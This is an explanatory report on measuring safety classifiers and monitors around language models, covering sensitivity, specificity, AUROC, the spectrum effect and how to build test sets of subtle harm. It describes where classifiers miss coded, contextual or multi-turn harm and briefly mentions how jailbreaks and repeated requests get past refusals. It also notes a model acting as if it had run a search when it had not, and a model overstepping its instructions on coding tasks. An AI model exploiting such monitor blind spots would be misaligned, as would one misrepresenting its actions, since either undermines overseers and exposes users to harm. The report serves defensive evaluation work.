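# Sensitivity and specificity in safety classifiers that must catch subtle harm

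## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that labels a message going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Developers place these classifiers around chatbots, image generators and AI agents, and the label helps determine whether the message is allowed, blocked or sent to a person for review. Other names for them are guards, guardrails, filters and monitors. The generator is the AI model whose requests and outputs the classifier checks. In most of this report, it is a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

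### The generator's own defences

A language model first learns to continue text and then to follow instructions. In safety training, a further round, developers teach it how to respond when someone asks for something harmful. They give the model example replies to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then score its own replies and adjust it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely (reinforcement learning).

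*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal training as the most common approach to making models safe, but cites recent work that found its effects shallow, since a model can learn to refuse without becoming reliably safe in what it writes. OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusal in 2025. Under the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the reward rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe output, so the model can give a partial answer, without usable detail, to a request that has both innocent and harmful uses. This makes a classifier's job a little harder, because it may have to judge partial answers as well as full answers and refusals.

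Safety training makes the generator refuse most openly harmful requests, but some users can still get past it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, say Google DeepMind monitors requests because current training is not robust enough on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same argument for "defense in depth", in which classifiers add further layers of protection around a model that already has safety training.

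### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the generator's reply. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that input classifiers often target people who are trying to get round the rules, while output classifiers look for text that breaks them. A reply is hard to judge alone, because "yes, two should be enough" could be about eggs or pills. Meta's instructions for its classifier Llama Guard, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, therefore require the user's request along with any reply being classified. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses classifiers that read the whole exchange in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

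A classifier can flag an output even when the generator responded appropriately. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

The third place to look is inside the generator. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These numbers are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the developer learns one weight for each number in the list. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, lightly simplified, the score for a request of *n* tokens is

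score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b ),

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are cheap because the generator has already done the expensive computation. They can also work while the text is still coming. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show a probe whose score starts near zero and climbs as a harmful request unfolds, with the alert at the first token that takes it over the line.

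Systems respond to a flag in different ways. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a flag for cybersecurity or biology sent the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company's early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions, according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A flag can also trigger a second check. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over traffic in areas such as self-harm and passes what they flag to a slower model that reasons about it. The fast classifier is a screener, and its misses are serious because they never reach the slower model.

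### Six classifiers that recur

- Llama Guard is Meta's family of language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" about a request or a reply and, if unsafe, list the categories of harm; version 3 has 8 billion parameters in its main form, and version 4 has 12 billion.
- WildGuard is an open 7-billion-parameter classifier for both requests and replies, built on the language model Mistral-7B, as Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, describe it.
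- Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a middle label, "controversial", and has a version that scores a reply token by token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).
- ShieldGemma is Google's family of open classifiers, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.
- gpt-oss-safeguard is OpenAI's pair of open models that take a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it.
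- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that returns one overall flag for a text or image, plus a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories.

Most classifiers learn from examples rather than from a written policy. Developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns whatever features distinguish the two groups. If the unsafe examples are mainly blunt requests, bluntness is one of the features it learns. For the moderation endpoint, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a repeating loop of de-identified real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples. gpt-oss-safeguard does not learn its policy from labeled examples, though OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

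### From a score to a flag

Nearly all of these classifiers produce a score, even those that appear to give only a word. With Llama Guard, for instance, a developer can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". The system flags any case that scores above a set value, called the threshold. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm, and the scale can change over time. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

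Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", roughly illustrates this tradeoff, because counting it as unsafe instead of safe is like lowering the threshold. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe, the classifier caught 46.75% of the unsafe prompts in their benchmark, and 89.12% of its flags were correct. When they counted it as unsafe, the same model caught 83.97%, and 68.79% of its flags were correct.

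### The four outcomes

Any flag-or-pass decision has four possible outcomes. The table below sorts 1,000 invented cases into them. "Truly harmful" means harmful according to the reference standard, which is the judgement, usually made by human experts, that the evaluator scores the classifier against.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 50 |
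| Truly harmless | 19 (false positives, or false alarms) | 931 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

All the common measures are ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful cases ÷ all cases | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| Specificity | harmless cases left alone ÷ all harmless cases | 931 ÷ 950 = 98% |
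| False-positive rate | harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases | 19 ÷ 950 = 2% |
| Precision | harmful cases flagged ÷ all flagged cases | 45 ÷ 64 = 70% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all cases | 976 ÷ 1,000 = 97.6% |

The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. In medicine, where several of these terms come from, precision is called the positive predictive value. Many published comparisons use F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS ÷ (P + S). Here F1 is 0.79.

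Accuracy is the least useful of these measures when harm is rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would get all 950 harmless cases right and have 95% accuracy.

Precision has a different weakness, because it depends heavily on prevalence. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 98%, but only one case in 200 is harmful, then in 10,000 cases the classifier catches 45 of the 50 harmful ones and raises 199 false alarms among the other 9,950. Its precision falls to 18%. By contrast, 54.7% of the 79,331 prompts that Harsh and colleagues assembled are labelled "unsafe", and on a mix like that the same classifier would have a precision of about 98%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a very poor guide to precision on a live service, where harm is far rarer. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but only if the harmful cases and the harmless ones remain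 the same sort of cases.

A sensitivity figure is almost meaningless without the false-positive rate at which it was measured, because a classifier that flags everything catches all harm. Evaluators usually fix the false-positive rate first and then measure sensitivity, but they use different rates and different data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares systems that each block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, allows false positives on 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. Alfano and colleagues allow them on up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless agent sessions. The three sensitivities therefore should not be compared directly.

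### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a popular measure that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,000 cases above contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the harmful case scored higher in 45,125 of them.

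A classifier with a high AUROC can still have a sensitivity of zero at a particular threshold. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 95% of the harmless cases and lower than the other 5%, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the threshold is set so that the classifier flags only 1% of harmless cases, every harmful case falls below it and is missed.

Real classifiers show a milder form of this effect. Karne scored WildGuard on 647 harmful requests worded indirectly. WildGuard's AUROC for separating these requests from harmless prompts was 0.96, but at a 1% false-positive rate it flagged 54% of them.

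### Overt and subtle harm

Harm is overt when the wording alone makes it clear. An example is "How to shoplift", which OpenAI gives for its "illicit" category. Harm is subtle when someone implies it, uses coded language, relies on context to convey it or builds it up over several turns.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a kind note to the friend who is taking their cat, "since I won't need her after Sunday". Someone moving abroad could write this. But if the user has spent the past hour talking about hopelessness, it is probably a coded reference to suicide, even though it contains no words associated with self-harm.

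A man tells a chatbot that his neighbour's porch light is blinking messages to him. The chatbot replies, warmly and politely, that he is right to trust what he has noticed and might like to keep a diary of the signals. The reply reinforces a delusion, though nothing in it is rude, violent or illegal. An input classifier would not help, because the harm is in the reply and the man asked for nothing harmful.

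In the last example, someone requests an ordinary act for a harmful reason. A person tells a household robot to put the wet-floor sign in the cupboard because the next visitor could do with a surprise. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports tests of robot instructions like this, where the task is routine and only the stated reason varies. Text classifiers flagged 92 to 98% of the instructions when the reason was blunt. At the two softer levels of wording they flagged 0 to 2%, except for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 6% and 33%. None of them flagged any harmless instructions, so their specificity on this test was 100%. One of the robot-control models tested, π0.5, completed the task in more than 95% of runs at every level.

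A harmful message is subtle when its wording does not make its aim plain, and it can still be serious. Karne calls how plainly the wording reveals the aim "explicitness" and defines it as independent of what the person is asking for. The coded note about the cat, for example, may be the most serious message a chatbot receives all day.

Suppose that the 50 harmful cases in the table of 1,000 are 44 overt requests and six subtle ones, and that the classifier catches all 44 overt requests and one subtle one. Every measure stays the same, including the 90% sensitivity. But if the generator would have refused the 44 overt requests anyway and answered the six subtle ones, the classifier has prevented one harmful answer out of six.

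The split is invented, but Karne found the same pattern in tests of seven classifiers, some reading text and some reading activations. Karne also sampled the generator to see which harmful requests it would answer. When the requests were worded indirectly and the false-positive rate was 1%, every classifier caught a larger share of the requests that the generator refused than of those it answered. The first share was between 1.1 and 6.4 times the second. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.85. How can a classifier with a high AUROC catch so few of the harmful requests that the generator would answer, and how could someone building, choosing or auditing a classifier find out?

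## Working out which harm remains after the generator's safety training

The generator acts as a first filter, so the classifier matters most for the harmful requests that get past it. These are a very different mix from the harmful requests that people send.

A classifier's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities for each kind of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. If p₁ is the share of harmful requests that belong to the first kind, and s₁ is the classifier's sensitivity on that kind, then overall sensitivity is

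S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ.

The s terms describe the classifier at a given threshold, and the p terms describe the set of test requests. S can therefore change while the classifier stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical test set contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are overt and 100 are subtle. A classifier catches 95% of the overt requests at its chosen threshold but only 20% of the subtle ones, which tend to get lower scores. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

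Suppose the generator refuses 99% of the overt requests and 40% of the subtle ones. It then answers 9 overt requests and 60 subtle ones.

| | Overt | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the classifier | 855 | 20 | 875 (87.5%) |
| Answered by the generator | 9 | 60 | 69 |
| Answered by the generator and caught by the classifier | 8.55 | 12 | 20.55 (30% of 69) |

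Subtle requests made up 10% of the original 1,000, but they make up 87% of the 69 that the generator answers. The classifier's sensitivity on those 69 is about 30%, although neither the classifier nor its threshold has changed. In general, if requests of kind i make up a share pᵢ of the original set and the generator answers a share aᵢ of them, their share of the answered requests is pᵢaᵢ divided by the sum of these products over all kinds.

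These figures are invented, but most of the text classifiers in the robot tests described earlier had a wider gap than the one between 95% and 20%.

The calculation assumes that the generator and the classifier make independent errors within each kind of harm, so the classifier catches 20% of subtle requests whether the generator answers or refuses them. This may be too generous, because the two can share blind spots. Without the assumption, the same percentages give only a range. In the best case, the generator answers all 20 of the subtle requests that the classifier can catch, along with nine overt requests that it can also catch, so sensitivity on the 69 is 29 ÷ 69, or 42%. In the worst case, the classifier misses all 69.

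The weights also affect which upgrades are worth buying. Suppose a buyer can choose between two upgrades to this classifier. Upgrade A catches every overt request but still only 20% of the subtle ones. Upgrade B still catches 95% of the overt requests but now catches 30% of the subtle ones. On the original 1,000 requests, A looks better, with a sensitivity of 92% against 88.5%. But on the 69 requests that the generator answers, A catches 21 and B catches between 26 and 27, so a buyer who goes by the benchmark will choose the upgrade that catches less of the remaining harm.

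Sensitivity also depends on the generator, so a figure measured behind one generator may not hold behind another, or behind the next version of the same one. If further safety training made the generator refuse every overt request, the classifier's sensitivity on the remaining harm would drop from 30% to 20%, even though the system as a whole would be slightly safer.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

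Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's sensitivity or specificity changes with the mix of mild and severe cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that a clinical study can misrepresent how well a test works in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

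The effect arises because many diseases come in degrees and every test has some error. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a fasting glucose level of 7.0 mmol/L. Someone whose true level is 7.1 could easily test below 7.0, while someone at 12 almost never would. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on what share of people with diabetes are just above 7.0. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated populations in which a fifth of people had a disease defined by a cutoff like this. Sensitivity was 85% when people's true values formed a single bell curve, but 98% when they formed two well-separated groups.

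Researchers can accidentally create two well-separated groups if they recruit sick people from one place and healthy people from another. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In one study, of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. If 10% of the patients a family doctor tests are infected, a positive result has a 78% chance of being right based on the first study's figures, but only a 50% chance based on the second's. A safety benchmark that contrasts blunt requests for weapons with requests for recipes has the same flaw as the first study.

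*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) reports a large difference in sensitivity between two groups of real patients. Two pathologists looked through a microscope for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in samples from patients with indigestion, 106 in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. A DNA test served as the reference standard. The pathologists found 100 of the 104 Portuguese infections (96.2%) but only 63 of the 95 Mozambican ones (66.3%).

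The likely reason is that mild infections were more common in Mozambique. Among the infections both methods detected, 20.6% of the Mozambican ones had a low density of bacteria, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese ones. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the pathologists could not grade the density of infections they had missed. But the gap remained when Lunet and colleagues left out patients who had taken drugs that might have lowered the density.

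*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) offers a cleaner demonstration because only the selection of cases changed. The researchers ran several COVID-19 antibody tests on blood from 856 residents of a German county. As the reference standard, they measured whether each person's blood could neutralise the virus. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 people whose neutralisation results fell in a middle range. The sensitivity of one commercial test rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, while its specificity hardly changed from 99.4%. Without the unclear cases, the tests' results closely resembled their manufacturers' published figures. Discarding every prompt on which annotators disagree from a safety benchmark may inflate measured sensitivity in the same way.

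The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Family doctors tend to refer patients with clearer symptoms, so a test can look more sensitive in a hospital than it would in the community. A generator's refusals have the opposite effect because they remove the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones. Mild disease is also often less urgent than severe disease, whereas a request with a hidden harmful purpose can be just as dangerous as one with an explicit harmful purpose.

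### What OpenAI publishes about the remaining harm

To apply the formula to a real system, a developer needs to know how often the generator answers each kind of harmful request. Some evidence appears in system cards, the reports on safety and capabilities that developers publish with new models.

OpenAI long tested its models with a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid. A language model graded each reply, and the score was the share of replies that did not break the policies. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), scores ranged from 98.8% to 100%, with a perfect score in six of the eight categories. This left almost no room to measure further improvement. OpenAI described the set as "relatively saturated" and announced that it would stop publishing the results.

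A harder set of conversations replaced it, modelled on real use and mostly several turns long. The same model's scores on the new set ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism. Its score for non-violent illicit behaviour fell from 100% on the old set to 82.6% on the new one, and its score for sexual content involving minors fell from 100% to 85.4%.

OpenAI had a similar problem with StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) into harmful requests. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. A classifier that does well on requests like the removed ones may only be catching what the generator already refuses.

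However, the harder set cannot be used to set the formula's weights, because OpenAI built it around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

For more realistic rates, OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain it in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The share of replies that break a policy is the forecast rate for the new model.

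OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains forecasts for the flagship version of that model, called Sol. They cover what the model itself would produce, before any classifier steps in:

- Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's policy would appear in 0.07% of turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5.
- Disallowed responses about mental health would appear in 0.02% of turns, down from 0.03%.
- Harassment would appear in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, or roughly 0.009%.

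These rates are low, but even at 0.02%, a service with ten million turns a day would produce 2,000 harmful replies daily. These would be hard to pick out, because in every 100,000 turns a classifier with 98% specificity would flag about 2,000 harmless ones and at most 20 harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues also measured rates in real traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. The table shows some of these rates beside the model's failure rates on the harder tests.

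| Kind of content | Failures on the harder tests | Rate in real traffic, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed the violence tests two and a half times as often as the sexual-content tests, yet in real traffic disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. It passed every test on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing but still produced some of both in real use. A developer who weighted each kind of harm by its test failures would put the most effort into the wrong kinds.

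OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.67. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, which excludes some of the most serious harms.

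The grading model may also introduce errors, and OpenAI concedes that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If it wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, that would account for half of the 0.02% figure for mental health. If it missed subtle harm, the true rate would be higher than the forecast, and the missed cases would be the ones a safety classifier most needs to catch.

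Even perfect forecasts would not show the split between overt and subtle requests, because OpenAI sorts the harm by topic and not by how plainly the user worded the request. A developer with its own logs could measure this split by replaying a sample of conversations, collecting the replies that break its policies, and having people sort the requests behind them into overt and subtle. The proportions would be the weights for the formula. Some harmful replies would fit neither group, as when a chatbot encourages a delusion that the user mentioned innocently, and would need a third group.

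An outside auditor has no such logs, but can get a rough estimate from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, at least for ordinary chat with OpenAI's models. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for other companies' models or for AI agents.

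The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no newer forecasts of disallowed content. OpenAI ran a simulation for Astra on its employees' coding tasks to see how often the model would overstep its instructions. Of 54,218 tasks, 0.063% were flagged for serious misbehaviour. Because that figure measures the model's own conduct, it doesn't update the forecasts for sexual content or mental health.

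The Astra card contains evidence that OpenAI regards subtle harm as a remaining problem. Some of its tests consist of conversations about self-harm or violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can make it clear. A classifier that reads one message at a time would be unlikely to catch such cases. OpenAI found significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests, and also ran them with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

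### The case for catching overt harm

The 30% in the worked example holds only if the generator refuses 99% of overt requests. Not every generator refuses that many, and one that does today may not after its next update.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening, an early variant with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the classifiers were probably compensating for a weakness in the model's own training.

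If the generator in the worked example had a similar lapse and began to answer half of the overt requests, it would answer 450 overt requests and 60 subtle ones, and the classifier would catch 86% of them. Some people also remove safety training on purpose, by retraining a model whose weights they can download. If such a model refused nothing, all 1,000 requests would remain, and the classifier's sensitivity would return to 87.5%. For anyone building on such a model, the ordinary benchmark figure is close to the right one, provided that the benchmark has the same mix of requests as the traffic.

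Users can also use jailbreaks to get past refusals that normally work. OpenAI tests jailbreaks on the model alone, and notes that its production classifiers make them much harder to carry out. A jailbreak may place a plainly harmful question inside a story or false instructions. The question is often still visible, and even when it isn't, the answer may be overt enough for an output classifier to catch.

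Repeating a request can work as well as a jailbreak. If a generator answers a harmful request 1% of the time, a user who sends it 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repetition alone will not get a request past it.

A flag on an overt request can be useful even when the generator refuses, because it is evidence about the account. Suppose a user asks how to secretly track an ex-partner's phone and gets a refusal. The next day, the user asks how to find a lost phone through a shared family account. Most people who ask the second question have lost a phone, but the first question makes an innocent explanation much less likely. The second message alone would not justify a flag.

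OpenAI already uses evidence of this kind. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 include automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter mode for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, in which the model refuses more of the requests that could serve good or bad ends. Overt flags could help identify these users, though some people who make blunt requests are only curious or testing the system. Someone who opens a new account, or who words every request carefully from the start, has no record of overt flags.

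## Building a test set of subtle harm and harmless look-alikes

The worked example assumed that the classifier catches 20% of subtle harmful requests. A developer needs subtle harmful cases with trustworthy labels to measure the real figure, and harmless cases that resemble them to measure false alarms. The six steps are to define the harm, collect subtle examples, pair each with a harmless case in similar wording, have experts label them all, measure how much the experts agree, and report results by degree of subtlety.

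### Defining the harm

Without instructions, most people would label a request for a bomb recipe the same way, but they would not all agree on the note to the friend who is taking the cat. The definition therefore has to specify what counts as harm before labeling begins.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle mental health crises. Before testing, the team defined a crisis as an acute state that may need urgent help, as distinct from a long-term disorder, and settled on six types plus a "no crisis" label. They added one type, risk-taking behaviour, after the experts on the team noticed that the draft didn't cover it.

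A definition can also require the harm to be subtle. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiaSafety, a dataset built from replies that are safe when read alone but unsafe in context. For example, "I think so" becomes unsafe when it answers a racist generalisation. The unsafe replies fall into five categories, such as ignoring a risk to the user's health or agreeing with a toxic statement. Sun and colleagues left out a sixth category, opinions on sensitive topics, because judgements vary too much between regions and individuals.

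### Real and synthetic cases

Real cases show how people write, but subtle harm is rare and hard to search for. Most of DiaSafety's 11,000 exchanges come from Reddit. To find unsafe ones, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 examples, had people label the replies it rated most suspicious, retrained it on those labels, and repeated this. The method saves a lot of labelling, but harm that the classifier cannot recognise is less likely to enter the dataset. A developer who searches this way should also label a random sample of traffic and add cases from user complaints and incident reports.

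Experts can write the cases that a search misses, and they should record where each one came from. The clinicians who wrote scenarios for the SAFE-Teen test, described below, stated whether each was based on one patient, several patients or a common pattern, or was invented.

Language models make it easy to write many more cases, and these may be harder to classify than those in older collections. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* that classifiers that did well on earlier sets of implied toxicity missed much of the implicitly toxic text that language models wrote. But if the same language model wrote both a classifier's training data and the test, a good score may only reflect familiarity with that model's style. Evaluators should therefore report results for real and synthetic cases separately.

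### Single messages and whole conversations

Labellers should see exactly what the classifier will see. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark containing fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which labellers had marked unsafe after reading the whole conversation. A classifier that receives only the fragment can label it correctly only by flagging harmless remarks too.

A developer can check whether a test set depends on context by training a classifier with the context and again without it. When Sun and colleagues did this, the average F1 score fell from 84.0% with context to 70.6% without it. For unauthorised medical advice it fell only from 94.5% to 90.9%, probably because medical words in the reply were enough to identify it. That category is therefore a poor test of whether a classifier uses context.

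Some harm appears only after many messages. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts for the teenager to reveal later. At a chosen point, such as when the chatbot refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one case, a chatbot gave no diagnosis when the teenager accepted its refusal, but when the teenager kept asking, by the seventh message it had told the teenager that they had depression.

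This kind of pushback raised failures on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points. Mock and colleagues also told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. This cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

SAFE-Teen tests chatbots rather than classifiers, and no real teenagers took part. Its branching method would still suit a classifier's test set, because it produces pairs of conversations that begin the same way but may differ in whether they turn harmful. Labellers should mark the first message where the harm becomes recognisable. Otherwise a classifier that flags the twentieth message gets the same credit as one that flags the fifth.

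### Requests and replies

A test set for a classifier that reads replies should include both harmful and harmless replies to both harmful and harmless requests. If every harmful reply follows a harmful request, the classifier can score well by judging the request alone.

Existing benchmarks contain very few harmful replies to harmless requests. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) took 600 random exchanges from three English benchmarks and translated them into seven Southeast Asian languages. Only 16 of the resulting 4,800 exchanges, equivalent to two of the original 600, paired a harmless request with a harmful reply.

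Tasawong and colleagues also wrote new exchanges about local taboos, and four annotators labelled each one. They examined the errors of Llama Guard 3, which they describe as the top-performing safeguard. It misclassified more than 99% of exchanges in which a harmful reply followed a safe request, often by labelling both safe. It correctly classified 87% of exchanges in which both the request and the reply were safe.

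The 99% figure mostly shows that Llama Guard passes replies that people found borderline, so it is less alarming than it looks. An exchange got the label "sensitive" when the annotators reached no clear majority. Tasawong and colleagues then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. Judging by their published counts, more than 95% of the exchanges behind the 99% figure had both a sensitive request and a sensitive reply. Llama Guard also wasn't the best classifier for this job, since Qwen3Guard scored higher on replies overall.

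A second result suggests that Llama Guard was partly judging replies by the request. When both request and reply were harmful, it flagged the request but passed the reply in 16% of cases. That share rose to 26% when the researchers hid the request while Llama Guard judged the reply.

### Pairing each case with a harmless look-alike

A good look-alike keeps as much as possible of the harmful case and changes only what makes it harmful. These invented pairs build on the earlier examples.

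| What changes | Harmful case | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation | After an hour about hopelessness, the user asks for a note to the friend taking the cat | After an hour about moving abroad, the user asks for the same note |
| The stated reason | "Put the wet-floor sign away, the next visitor could do with a surprise" | "Put the wet-floor sign away, the floor is dry now" |
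| The reply | The chatbot tells the man to trust what he has noticed about the porch light | The chatbot says that this sounds frightening and asks whether he has told anyone |

A harmless request must share more than a topic with a harmful one to be a difficult look-alike. In another part of SEA-SafeguardBench, native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful request about the same local topic, such as a festival or a landmark. Most classifiers separated these easily because intent was usually clear despite the local references.

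Specificity, like sensitivity, is a weighted average, so easy harmless cases inflate it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of look-alikes but only 0.1% of easy cases such as recipes and maths questions. On a set of 900 easy cases and 100 look-alikes, it raises about 21 false alarms. Its specificity is 97.9% on the whole set but only 80% on the look-alikes. Easy cases inflate AUROC in the same way. If a classifier's AUROC is 0.99 against the easy cases and 0.70 against the look-alikes, it is 0.96 on the whole set.

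*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average specificity of about 99% for four versions of its classifier, HERALD, across seven sets of harmless prompts. Every version scored 100% on the code and maths sets, but only 94 to 97% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. One version wrongly flagged 6.1% of the Alpaca prompts, more than four times its average rate.

Easy cases still help forecast the number of false alarms on a live service, where most traffic is easy. For that purpose, they should be a random sample of the service's own traffic, and their false-positive rate should be calculated separately.

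### What over-refusal sets add

Over-refusal sets contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They were designed to find chatbots that refuse too much, but they also reveal classifiers that react to individual words. XSTest, one of the most widely used, has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). One of the safe prompts asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. OR-Bench (2025) is another such set.

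Recent classifiers do fairly well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for its classifier, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a later one. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so these rates amount to 12 and 10 false alarms. That difference is too small to show that the later classifier is better.

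XSTest's harmless prompts resemble overt harm because they use alarming words with an innocent meaning, whereas subtle harm is expressed in innocent words. A classifier could allow every safe prompt in XSTest and still flag everyone who asks for help giving away a cat. An over-refusal set like XSTest is therefore useful alongside look-alikes written for the subtle cases, but cannot replace them.

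### Labelling and agreement

At least three people with relevant expertise should label each case independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two of them give the same label, but this can mislead when harm is rare. If two experts each call 10% of cases harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

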